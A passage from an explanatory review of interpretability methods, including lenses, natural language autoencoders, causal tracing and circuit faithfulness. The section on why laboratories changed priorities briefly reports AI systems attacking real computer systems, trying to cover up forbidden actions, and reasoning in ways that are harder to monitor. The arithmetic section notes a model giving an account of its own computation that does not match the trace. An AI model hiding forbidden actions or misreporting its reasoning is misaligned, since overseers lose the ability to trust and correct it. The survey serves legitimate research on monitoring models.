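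Routing may make expert neurons look more specialised than they are. A router sends each expert a selected set of tokens, so the tokens that most strongly activate that expert's neurons will tend to be similar. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Nobody has reported this check for the model that Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

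Goodfire's other numbers also need careful interpretation. Random text is an easy contrast for the 95% test, because a rough description such as "about Colorado" would rule out most of it. A harder test would use passages that nearly fit the description. Bushnaq's warning about autoencoders also applies to neurons, since a small rise in a strong model's loss can be equivalent to a large reduction in training compute.

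testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises the question of which prompts the evidence covers. One of the original reasons for reverse-engineering models was to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations that nobody had tried. A neuron's rare second role could matter most in just those situations, and a description based on its strong activations in ordinary text might miss it. It is also unknown whether the findings hold for commercial models with unpublished architectures.

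In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by what activates them and what they contribute, then used them to detect harmful text and steer models. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered behaviour about as well as trained methods. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey writes that over the past year Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted substantially from the long-term aim of finding the right units for a complete account of a model towards work that could help AI safety immediately or within 18 months. This work includes monitoring models' internal activations and investigating the causes of unwanted behaviour.

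## Reading intermediate activations as words

Circuits and attribution scores mainly show which parts of a model mattered. Other methods describe what a single activation contains, usually in a list of words or a few sentences that a person can read directly. They don't need a counterfactual prompt. But an activation can contain information that the model doesn't use, so these methods also need causal tests.

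### Probes and the logit lens

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. To test whether the activations indicate that a passage is in Spanish, they collect activations from Spanish and other passages, label them, and train the probe to tell them apart. If the probe succeeds on new passages, the activations contain information about the language in a form that a simple formula can extract. The tutorial *J-Space* (2026) points out that this does not show that the model uses the information. A probe also detects only properties that researchers chose to look for.

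The logit lens needs no labels or training. It takes the residual stream h at an intermediate layer and treats it as the final one:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(h))

Here norm is the model's final normalisation and W_U is its output table. The result is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. Direct logit attribution applies W_U to the output of one component.

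*J-Space* gives an example from Gemma 3 4B, a model with 34 layers, on the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower layers shown, the logit lens returns words such as "been" and "not". "Spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, followed by "eight" at layer 29. The model may well have identified the spider earlier, but in directions that the output table can't decode.

A tuned lens is meant to correct for this with a linear map for each layer, trained to match the model's final prediction. Because of this training, it can skip intermediate steps. If "spider" in the middle of the model usually leads to "eight" at the end, the map can learn to turn one into the other, and the reader sees only "eight".

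### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, replaces the remaining layers with their average effect. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it in July 2026. They start from a small change δ to the stream at layer ℓ and position t. The final stream at position t′ then changes by approximately

(∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t) · δ

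The part in brackets is the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives that relates every number in the intermediate stream to every number in the final one. The position t′ can be the same as t or later, because attention heads carry the change forward. The lens uses the average of these matrices over all such pairs of positions in 1,000 prompts that resemble the model's training text:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

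J-lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

If J_ℓ left every vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens. Each row of the matrix W_U J_ℓ corresponds to one token in the vocabulary and is a direction in the stream at layer ℓ, called that token's lens vector. Shone and Dunlap used these readings to choose neurons.

A Jacobian from one prompt mixes the model's general tendency to output a word with how that prompt uses the concept. In an invented example, a small push in one direction raises the score of "spider" by 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5 on three prompts. It also raises the score of "eight" by 0.9 on the first prompt, which is a question about legs, but not on the other two. From the first prompt alone, the direction would seem to mean "eight". Averaged over the three prompts, the increases are 0.5 for "spider" and 0.3 for "eight", and with more prompts about other things, the average for "eight"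 would fall towards zero.

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes more formally how averaging favours directions that influence the output in the same way across contexts and over many positions. In tests on several open models, the lens directions had these properties more strongly than random directions.

A plain average also has drawbacks. According to *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), most of the useful signal comes from a small share of position pairs, and the rest act as noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, also found that some positions have very noisy gradients. Their J++ lens groups similar activations, computes a separate Jacobian for each group, and learns weights that mostly discard the bad groups. It also uses relevance propagation in the backward pass. In their preliminary tests, it found intermediate reasoning steps more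 reliably than the original lens.

On the spider prompt in Gemma, the J-lens shows "spiders" from layer 21, several layers before the logit lens does. But in roughly the first third of a model's layers, the J-lens output is mostly noise. Either those layers contain nothing that the model could put into words, or one linear map is too crude to approximate so many later layers.

Results from a nonlinear method suggest that the second explanation is at least partly right. *iLens* (Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) keeps the model's real MLP blocks but lets the chosen position attend only to itself, so no information can arrive from other words. Across 18 language models, it often recovered concepts at earlier layers than linear lenses did. However, the remaining MLP blocks may compute a concept that the activation only implied, so recovering "spider" from an early layer doesn't prove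 that the model had already identified it there.

Concepts longer than a token are another problem, because the lens has vectors only for single tokens. If a model splits numbers into digits, for example, the lens has no vector for 22, even if the model represents that number internally.

### Swapping one word for another

To test whether a model uses what the lens shows, Gurnee and colleagues exchange two concepts inside the activation:

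h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V contains the two lens vectors, c holds the amount of each in the activation, and σ swaps the two amounts. If an activation contains 3.0 of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", it contains 0.5 of "spider" and 3.0 of "ant" after the swap, and everything else stays the same. Swapping the two in Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

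On 50 such two-step questions, the swap produced the answer that fitted the new concept in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answers did. This suggests that the model identifies the animal first, and that the swap doesn't change the answer directly through an overlap between the vectors for "spider" and "8".

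Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the lens vectors matter more than the rest of the activation. They built a vector for each concept by averaging the activations on prompts about it, without using the lens. They split this vector into a part made of at most 25 lens vectors and a remainder, and swapped each part separately. In one test, the model had to name an item it had been told to think of, and a swap succeeded if the new item reached the top five predictions. In the other, the model answered two-step questions, and the new answer had to become the top prediction.

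| What they swapped | Naming an item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| Lens part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the lens part held at its original value | 0% | 6% |

The lens part accounted for only 6–7% of the concept vectors' variance in the first test and about 10–15% in the second, but it produced most of the effect. The first result follows partly from the definition of the lens vectors, which are the directions that influence what the model outputs. The two-step questions are a better test because the model never outputs the intermediate concept.

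The swaps are unreliable. In a test of 192 swaps across 16 kinds of question, such as a country's capital or language, 76 produced the expected answer. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised this to 101. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words, possibly because the model represents small numbers in directions that the lens vectors miss.

### Present but unused

A reading can be correct without explaining the model's behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages that did not name the language they were written in, and swapped the lens vector for that language with the vector for another. One passage was in Spanish, and the "Spanish" vector was swapped for "French". When asked for an author who wrote in the language of the passage, the model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent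 Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in both tasks. Across eight passages, swaps almost always changed the answers to questions about the language but had almost no effect on continuations.

The lens can also miss information that the model uses. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When it was asked how long the lines were, numbers did appear, and swapping them changed its answer. So a word's absence from the lens is weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

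Removing lens vectors gave a similar pattern. At each position, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active vectors across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while scores on sentiment classification and multiple-choice knowledge questions barely changed.

Lens vectors cannot be the only route by which models reach decisions, because in at least one case the decisions depended entirely on the rest of the activation. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) studied a task in which a model accepted 46.7% of items. Swapping only the lens part of the activation left acceptance between 45.0% and 46.7%, whether that part had 5 lens vectors or 200. Swapping only the remainder reduced acceptance to zero, as a full swap did. A random change of the same size outside the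 lens part reduced it only to 35%, so general damage doesn't explain the result.

Anthropic also asked an outside researcher for a public review. The reviewer found the evidence for a shared store of intermediate results convincing, especially the swaps in multi-step reasoning, but thought the lens captured that store only approximately. The reviewer's team reproduced several of the experiments on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, using a lens averaged over 25 prompts. On some of the team's prompts, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept, so the control for overlap was less clear in Qwen than in Claude. The reviewer recommended the lens more for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them, because nobody had yet collected enough data on its false positive rate.

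### Describing an activation in sentences

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) can express more than single tokens. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a short description. The second, the reconstructor, gets only this text and has to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average of

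‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the original activation and ĥ is the rebuilt one. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a better reconstruction.

The verbalizer wrote nonsense when the copies were untrained, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both parts on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at a given point in a text. After this initial training, the two parts together explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations. After the main training, they explained 60–80%.

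The training objective does not require the text to be true. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "Paris" whenever an activation represented Rome, and the reconstructor learned to map "Paris" back to the activation for Rome. The reconstruction could be perfect even though every description was false. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue on these grounds that reconstruction tests whether a text identifies an activation, not whether the text describes it correctly.

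Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the exact wording probably carries little hidden information. But these checks would not catch the Paris example, because a French translation would still contain "Paris". *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) instead changed individual claims and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. It found cases where the reconstruction depended on a false claim.

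### Useful descriptions with invented details

The descriptions contain information about the original texts. For Claude Opus 4.6, a grader that saw only the descriptions answered 86% of classification questions about the texts correctly, up from 83% before the main training. But the descriptions also contained a substantial share of false claims, and this share stayed about the same throughout training. General themes were correct more often than details were. For a text about Korean historical records, for instance, one description named a chronicle that the text did not mention.

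On average, deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify which claims in a particular description were false. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. One language model answered questions about a text using only the NLA's description. Another split the description into separate claims and compared each with the text.

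| Model under study | Classification questions answered correctly | Claims unsupported or contradicted by the text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 76.4% |

A description can be useful even when it is mostly wrong. One text gave "Jonn Hart" as a stage name and Di'Jonn Grizzell as the man's real name. The NLA's description correctly indicated that the text was revealing someone's real name, but it included several made-up names, including Kristopher Ellis. The percentages in the last column may overstate the problem somewhat, because a correct claim about what the model predicted would come next could count as unsupported by the text so far.

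When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims and writing errors became more common as reconstruction improved. The rate of false claims stayed flat in the Claude NLAs, though the two groups' measures were not identical. Lek and colleagues also trained a version that must capture the range of activations a description could fit, rather than rebuild one activation. This version limited the growth in unsupported claims and kept much of the gain in usefulness, but it still does not reward truth directly.

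### Editing a description

To test whether a description captures something the model uses, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edit it and rebuild the activation from both the original and edited versions. They add the difference between the two rebuilt vectors to the model's own activation. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The NLA's description of the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and added the difference only at the line break.

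When the change was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. But the steering worked only about half the time, and some completions were garbled. Replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, though it worked on Claude Haiku 3.5 at a layer where earlier research had found rhyme planning.

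The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the change might just have made that word more likely. In a second test, the user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt offered a reward for even numbers, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered with the resulting difference at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered with a random vector. This is better evidence that the description captured something the model used, since the edit did not mention any number the model might say. However, the behaviour itself changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers had difficulty reproducing it through Anthropic's public interface.

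NLAs also require a lot of compute. Training one for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors, and each activation needs a description of about 500 tokens. The J-lens needs only one matrix per layer once the averages have been computed.

### Why two laboratories changed priorities

Researchers already use both tools to audit models, mainly to find possible explanations that they then check by other means. Neither tool reconstructs the algorithm that produced an activation, but a partial reading can be enough to suggest an explanation. Two of the largest interpretability teams have made similar judgements about the field as a whole.

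In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that near-complete reverse engineering still seemed far out of reach, while incomplete understanding had already produced useful results. They wanted to measure progress with proxy tasks, concrete tests that would show whether a method helps with a real safety problem.

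Their experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason. They had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately these networks reconstructed activations with few active features, but they could not say what a smaller reconstruction error meant for understanding a model. They learned more from practical tests. For example, they had predicted that classifiers built on a few of these features would perform better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly wrong.

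The team did not call for an end to more ambitious work. One critic replied that researchers who choose projects by their expected practical benefit may miss fundamental discoveries, whose uses are hard to predict. This is a fair objection to the whole field choosing projects this way, but a weaker one to a single team doing so.

Anthropic's team described its change of direction in December 2026. Lindsey attributes the change partly to newer models doing more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey also points to cases in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Long before anyone can explain the whole network, investigators often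 need to know what a model was representing when it acted.

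## What component tracing has shown about grammar, facts and arithmetic

The circuit for the Mary and John sentences explains how one small model completes one sentence pattern. Researchers have since used the same tools to study broader abilities, such as parsing a sentence, recalling a fact or adding two numbers. In some cases they have found only which components an ability depends on, while in others they have also identified the steps involved.

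### Sentences with two readings

"After the politician signed the bill" can continue in two ways. If "the bill" is the object of "signed", a comma comes next. If "the bill" begins a new clause, the next word could be "was". Linguists call the second kind a garden path sentence, because people tend to assume the first reading and have to go back when they reach "was".

In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) looked for the features that make one continuation more probable than another. They tested Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B on 24 sentences of this type and 24 like "The guitarist knew the song", which could continue with a full stop or "was". They used integrated gradients to estimate how much each sparse autoencoder feature affected the difference in probability between the two continuations. They then kept the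 features whose estimated effect exceeded a threshold and labelled them by hand.

Most features in Pythia's early layers respond to single words. One is active only on "the", which doesn't indicate the right reading but still affects the model's choice. The later layers contain features for grammatical roles, including subjects, objects, and places where a subordinate clause could end.

To test these labels, Hanna and Mueller changed the features while Pythia was running. At "bill", they set the subject features to a high value and the object features to zero. They also switched the end-of-clause features on at "signed" and off at "bill". The model then gave "was" a higher probability than the comma. A similar change in the other direction made the full stop the more likely continuation in the guitarist sentences. Changing the same number of random features had no effect. The interventions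 also worked on a larger set of about 15,900 sentences.

The result was weaker in Gemma. In the guitarist sentences, the intervention raised the probability of a full stop from 0.000005 to 0.004 and lowered that of "was" to one in a billion. The full stop became more likely than "was", but some other word was probably more likely than either.

The labelled features also account for only part of the behaviour, as their faithfulness scores show.

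| Model | Sentence type | Features in the circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | "signed the bill" | 65 | 3.48 |
| Pythia-70M | "knew the song" | 155 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 2B | "signed the bill" | 182 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 2 2B | "knew the song" | 179 | 0.07 |

A score of 0.07 means the circuit reproduced 7% of the model's logit difference, even though Hanna and Mueller had left all the features in Gemma's first three layers intact. The score of 3.48 is far too high, probably because that circuit lacks many features that favour the comma. Getting close to 1 took many hundreds of features in Pythia and more than 1,000 in Gemma. That is too many to label by hand, and automatic labelling tended to miss grammatical roles.

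So the grammatical features influence the model's choice, but most of what determines that choice in Gemma is still unlabelled. Hanna and Mueller also didn't test the edges between features, so we don't know how the features combine.

On ambiguous sentences, Pythia activated features for both readings at once, which suggests that it does not commit to one. The researchers also asked Gemma yes-or-no questions about the completed sentences, and it answered 71% correctly for one sentence type and 83% for the other. The circuits for answering shared almost no features with the circuits for continuing the sentences, contrary to what the researchers expected, and changing the grammatical features barely affected accuracy. Many of the most influential features simply favoured "Yes" or "No". An explanation of how a model continues a sentence may therefore reveal little about how it answers questions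 about that sentence.

### Neurons for one language

A multilingual model could use the same neurons for every language or reserve some for each. Earlier researchers looked for language-specific neurons by measuring how often each neuron was active on text in each language. But a neuron can be active on Vietnamese text without affecting the output. In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) instead used AttnLRP to measure how much each MLP neuron in Llama 2 7B contributed to the output on English, Chinese and Vietnamese text.

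They looked for neurons whose relevance was concentrated in a few texts when the language was, say, Vietnamese, but not when it was English or Chinese. Their measure of concentration was kurtosis:

kurtosis = E[(R − μ)⁴] / σ⁴

R is the neuron's relevance on one text, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its relevance over many texts, and E is the average. A neuron with a relevance of 4 on half the texts and 6 on the other half has a kurtosis of 1, while one with a relevance of 10 on a tenth of the texts and 0 on the rest has a kurtosis of 8.1. Kurtosis is an odd way to find language neurons, because a neuron that contributed equally to every Vietnamese text would score low. Le and Li acknowledge that other statistics might capture different aspects of specialisation.

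Le and Li then set the chosen neurons to zero and gave the model a multiple-choice test in each language. The table shows how many percentage points each score fell. Each random set contained as many neurons as the set it was matched to.

| Neurons set to zero | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen for English | 11.0 | 6.7 | 9.1 |
| Chosen for Chinese | 2.1 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| Chosen for Vietnamese | 10.6 | 6.5 | 14.9 |
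| Random, matched to the English set | 3.3 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| Random, matched to the Chinese set | 2.0 | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| Random, matched to the Vietnamese set | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The Vietnamese set is the clearest success. Masking it cut the model's Vietnamese score by 40% and its English score by 23%. The English set is hardly specific to English, since masking it cut the English and Vietnamese scores by about 24% each. Masking the Chinese set lowered the Chinese score less than masking random neurons did. Le and Li write that their method was more selective than random masking in every setting, but in this test the Chinese set scored 0.08 on their selectivity measure and the random set scored 0.15.

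The pattern also changed with the type of test. When the model wrote free answers, which GPT-4o graded from 1 to 10, removing the Vietnamese set lowered the English grade by 1.1 and the Vietnamese grade by only 0.2. In the chat version of the model, the same set was much more selective on the multiple-choice tests, lowering the Vietnamese score by 12 points and the others by 2 to 3. Le and Li conclude that the neurons favour certain languages but also take part in shared computation. The Vietnamese results support this fairly well, but the Chinese results give it much less support. Masking also cannot show what any of these neurons do for a language.

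### Where a model keeps a fact

In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing to find where a model recalls facts. It is a form of denoising, the version of activation patching that tries to restore an answer. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle:

1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in the city of" and save the activations. The probability of "Seattle" is 0.923.
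2. Add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" and run the model again. The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the original outputs of a few neighbouring MLP layers at one token. Record the probability of "Seattle".

The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that returns:

effect = (p_restored − p_noised) / (p_original − p_noised)

If restoring some layers brought the probability back to 0.47, for example, the effect would be 0.469 / 0.922, or about a half.

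Meng and colleagues found that early-to-middle MLP layers had large effects at the last token of the subject (here the end of "Needle"). They concluded that these layers store facts, and built an editing method, ROME, on that basis. ROME changes one weight matrix in an MLP block to make the model give a new answer, such as a different city for the Space Needle. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, ROME normally edits layer 6. The edits worked, which seemed to confirm that the facts were stored in these layers.

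Hase and colleagues tested this fact by fact, tracing 652 facts that GPT-J recalled correctly and editing each at several layers. Facts with larger tracing effects at a layer were generally no easier to edit there. The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. For many facts, the largest tracing effects were outside the layers that ROME and its successor normally edit.

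ROME's results alone leave little variation to explain, because its average success was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last. They also tried three other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variation, which left more for tracing to explain. Tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points to the variation explained.

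These results refute the idea that causal tracing shows which layer to edit. They also mean that a successful edit at a layer is not evidence that the model stored the fact there. The tracing results themselves still hold, since restoring those activations does bring the answer back. Tracing finds activations that carry information about the fact, while editing finds weights that can change the model's output. Because all layers add to the same residual stream, an edit at one layer can override what another contributes. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. Their evidence comes from short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters.

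### More than one layer

A model's knowledge of a fact is also spread over more than one layer. In *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used ACDC to find circuits for 14 kinds of knowledge in GPT-2 medium, including countries' languages, the colours of fruit and stereotypes about occupations. Attention heads and MLP blocks in many layers contributed to recall.

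In their account of how a model completes "The official language of France is", relation heads attend to the words that specify what kind of fact to recall. Mover heads carry information from "France" to the last token, and MLP blocks gradually build up the answer. After a ROME edit, the new information mostly enters at the edited layer, and later mover heads carry it to the last token. This may be why edits work at many layers, at least when there are mover heads after the edited layer.

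To test the circuits, Yao and colleagues removed the rest of the model and checked whether the right answer was still among the ten most likely tokens. On the facts used to build them, the circuits succeeded 73% of the time on average, while the full model succeeded nearly every time. The circuits got all the capital cities right but only 20% of the fruit colours. Random circuits of the same size failed completely on new facts.

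On those new facts, the circuits scored slightly higher than the model, 47% against 44%. For countries' languages, the circuit scored 75% and the model 16%. Yao and colleagues suggest that components outside the circuit had been adding noise. That may be true, but a circuit that scores so much higher than the model does not reproduce its behavior, and some of the difference may come from their use of zero ablation.

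### Reading the prompt or using memory

A prompt can contradict what a model learned in training. If a passage describes Mike Tyson as a New York firefighter, a model asked about his job could answer "firefighter" from the passage or "boxer" from memory. Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, used AttnLRP to find which attention heads support each kind of answer in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B:

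1. Give the model questions with altered passages, and add up each head's positive relevance to the false answer from the passage.
2. Ask questions without a passage, keep those the model answers correctly, and score each head again.
3. Subtract the second average from the first. The 100 heads with the highest results are the in-context heads, and the 100 with the lowest are the parametric heads, which draw on stored knowledge.

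They then ablated the heads and measured recall, here the share of the expected answer that appears in the reply. Removing 20 heads of the relevant type, out of Llama's 1,024, reduced recall by 14–64%, depending on the dataset and type of question, and removing 100 reduced it by 44–69%. Removing random heads made little difference. The heads were identified using a single dataset, but removing them had similar effects on a second one. Removing about 20 in-context heads reduced recall as much as removing 100 heads that an earlier method had selected based on their attention weights.

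In-context and parametric heads are not fully separate. Removing parametric heads had little effect when the answer was in the passage, but removing in-context heads also harmed answers from memory. Kahardipraja and colleagues suspected that some in-context heads read the question, so they measured how much relevance reached the attention weights on the question and on the answer in the passage. This separated task heads, which read the question, from retrieval heads, which copy the answer. Relevance propagation that treats attention weights as constants could not have made this distinction.

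The researchers tested each role with an intervention on short biographies. The scores are recall for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Heads | Intervention | Recall | With random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Insert their outputs from a question about one person into another person's biography, which has no question | 95% | 18% |
| Retrieval | Make them attend to a poem title hidden in a biography | 93% | 16% |
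| Parametric | Insert their outputs from a statement about one person into a question about another | 39% | 7% |

The evidence for task heads is strong because their outputs made the model answer a question that was not in the prompt. The retrieval test shows that retrieval heads copy what they attend to, but it does not explain how they find the answer, since the researchers chose where the heads attended. Parametric heads carried the stored fact in well under half of cases. Kahardipraja and colleagues left open how the heads work with MLP blocks, which also contribute to factual recall.

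A simple classifier used the outputs of retrieval heads to tell whether an answer came from the passage or from memory. Given one answer of each kind, it ranked the passage answer higher at least 94% of the time.

A model also needs a way to decline questions it cannot answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that favour declining to answer and are active by default. When a question contains a familiar name, such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known answer" features suppress these default features. When researchers activated the "known answer" features for an unknown name, Michael Batkin, the model answered that he played chess. But such interventions had to be much stronger than normal activations, and activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan,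 so the traced features are only part of the mechanism.

### Keeping track of what is in a box

Stories and computer programs often describe things that change. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied a simple case with seven boxes. A prompt lists what each box contains, gives instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1" and "Remove the jar from Box 2", and ends with "Box 1 contains the".

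A natural way to solve this is to update a list of all the boxes after each instruction. To check whether CodeLlama-13B does this, Tang and colleagues trained linear probes on its activations at the final "the". Probes for the location of every object were right less than 30% of the time for objects in the prompt (chance was about 12%). Probes for whether an object was in the box in question were right nearly 90% of the time (chance was 50%). The earlier contents of that box did not appear in earlier layers either. The model seems to collect the relevant information only at the end, all at once. But a linear probe can miss information in a more complicated form, so their later interventions are stronger evidence.

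For "Put the watch into Box 1", path patching revealed a chain of four groups of heads. Heads at "Box 1" in this sentence collect the position of "watch" in the text. Heads at the final mention of "Box 1" retrieve that position, and another group passes it to the last token. The final group attends to the position and raises the logit of the word there. Tang and colleagues checked that the signal was a position by patching in activations from a prompt with different objects in a different order. The model then often named the object in its own prompt that was at the position taken from the other prompt.

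Removing an object works differently. Tang and colleagues trained probes to tell whether an object was absent from a box, present or removed, then erased the information the probes detected. Erasing it at the word for the removed object made the model list the object again, but erasing it at the box number did not. They concluded that the model tags the object as removed without specifying which box it was removed from. In the original test each object appeared only once, so this shortcut always gave the right answer.

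The explanation predicts errors in situations the original test did not include. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 prompts for each of three situations and measured how often the model wrongly left out the object.

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
| There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3. Remove the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
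| Remove the peach from Box 1, then put it in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

The two pills are the fairest test, because the hat instruction makes no sense and might also leave a person unsure how to respond. Erasing the tag at the best layer corrected about three quarters of the pill errors in both models. But the larger model almost never failed with the peach, so it must have some way to take the order of instructions into account. Tang and colleagues could not find the circuit that connects the tag to the answer. They also saw signs of a weaker mechanism that does depend on the box.

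### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers without writing out any steps. For 36 + 59, they found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, and the other works out its last digit. They describe a feature on the last-digit path that works like an entry in a table. It is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it makes answers ending in 5 more likely.

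Together, the two paths determine the answer. Suppose the approximate path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, and the other path gives a last digit of 5. The only number that fits both is 95. The model never needs to carry a 1 from one column to the next.

When someone asks Claude how it got 95, it describes the usual school method, including carrying the 1. This explanation is plausible and would give the right answer, but it does not describe the computation the researchers traced. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of calculating.

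This evidence against the model's account is only as strong as the trace. Anthropic's summary reports an intervention for the Dallas question, but for addition it describes only the paths. It also says that the method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that some of the mechanisms researchers see may be artifacts of the tools. The trace could therefore have missed a carrying step. However, none of the methods in the *MIB* benchmark convincingly found a carry variable in Gemma or Llama, which is what we would expect if models often add without one.

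Other models also use methods that people are unlikely to describe. According to Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator*, Llama 3.1 8B works out which month comes six months after August by converting August to 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February. It represents the numbers as positions on circles. On a circle that repeats every ten, for example, 4 and 14 are at the same point, so the position represents the last digit.

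### Knowing where and knowing how

Causal tracing and CRANE mainly identify which layers or neurons affect an answer, but many different computations inside those components could produce the same results. Studies of the features for ambiguous sentences and the heads for reading a prompt also proposed what these components do, and interventions supported those roles. We still don't know how the grammatical features combine, or how a retrieval head finds the right words to copy.

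The explanations of addition and of the boxes describe a sequence of steps, so they give more detail about how a model does the task and are easier to prove wrong. Ablation can show that a component matters without showing what it computes. The removal tag explanation also implied that a model would lose track of a second pill. Nobody had tested for this mistake, and CodeLlama often made it.

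## Whether a high faithfulness score identifies the right circuit

The correct circuit for a naturally trained model isn't known, so researchers usually choose between candidates by their faithfulness scores. Since 2024, several studies have examined how much these scores depend on the details of the test, and whether a higher score means a better circuit.

### One circuit, many scores

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the circuit for the Mary and John sentences. Wang and colleagues had obtained the published score of 87% by replacing the outputs of whole heads with mean activations, except at the word positions where the circuit uses those heads. Under other reasonable versions of the test, the same circuit scored above 100% or below 0%.

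| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Use resampled activations instead of means | Lower, though for edges the difference was not statistically significant |
| Ignore the word positions at which the circuit uses each head | Lower |
| Calculate the means from more prompts | Higher |
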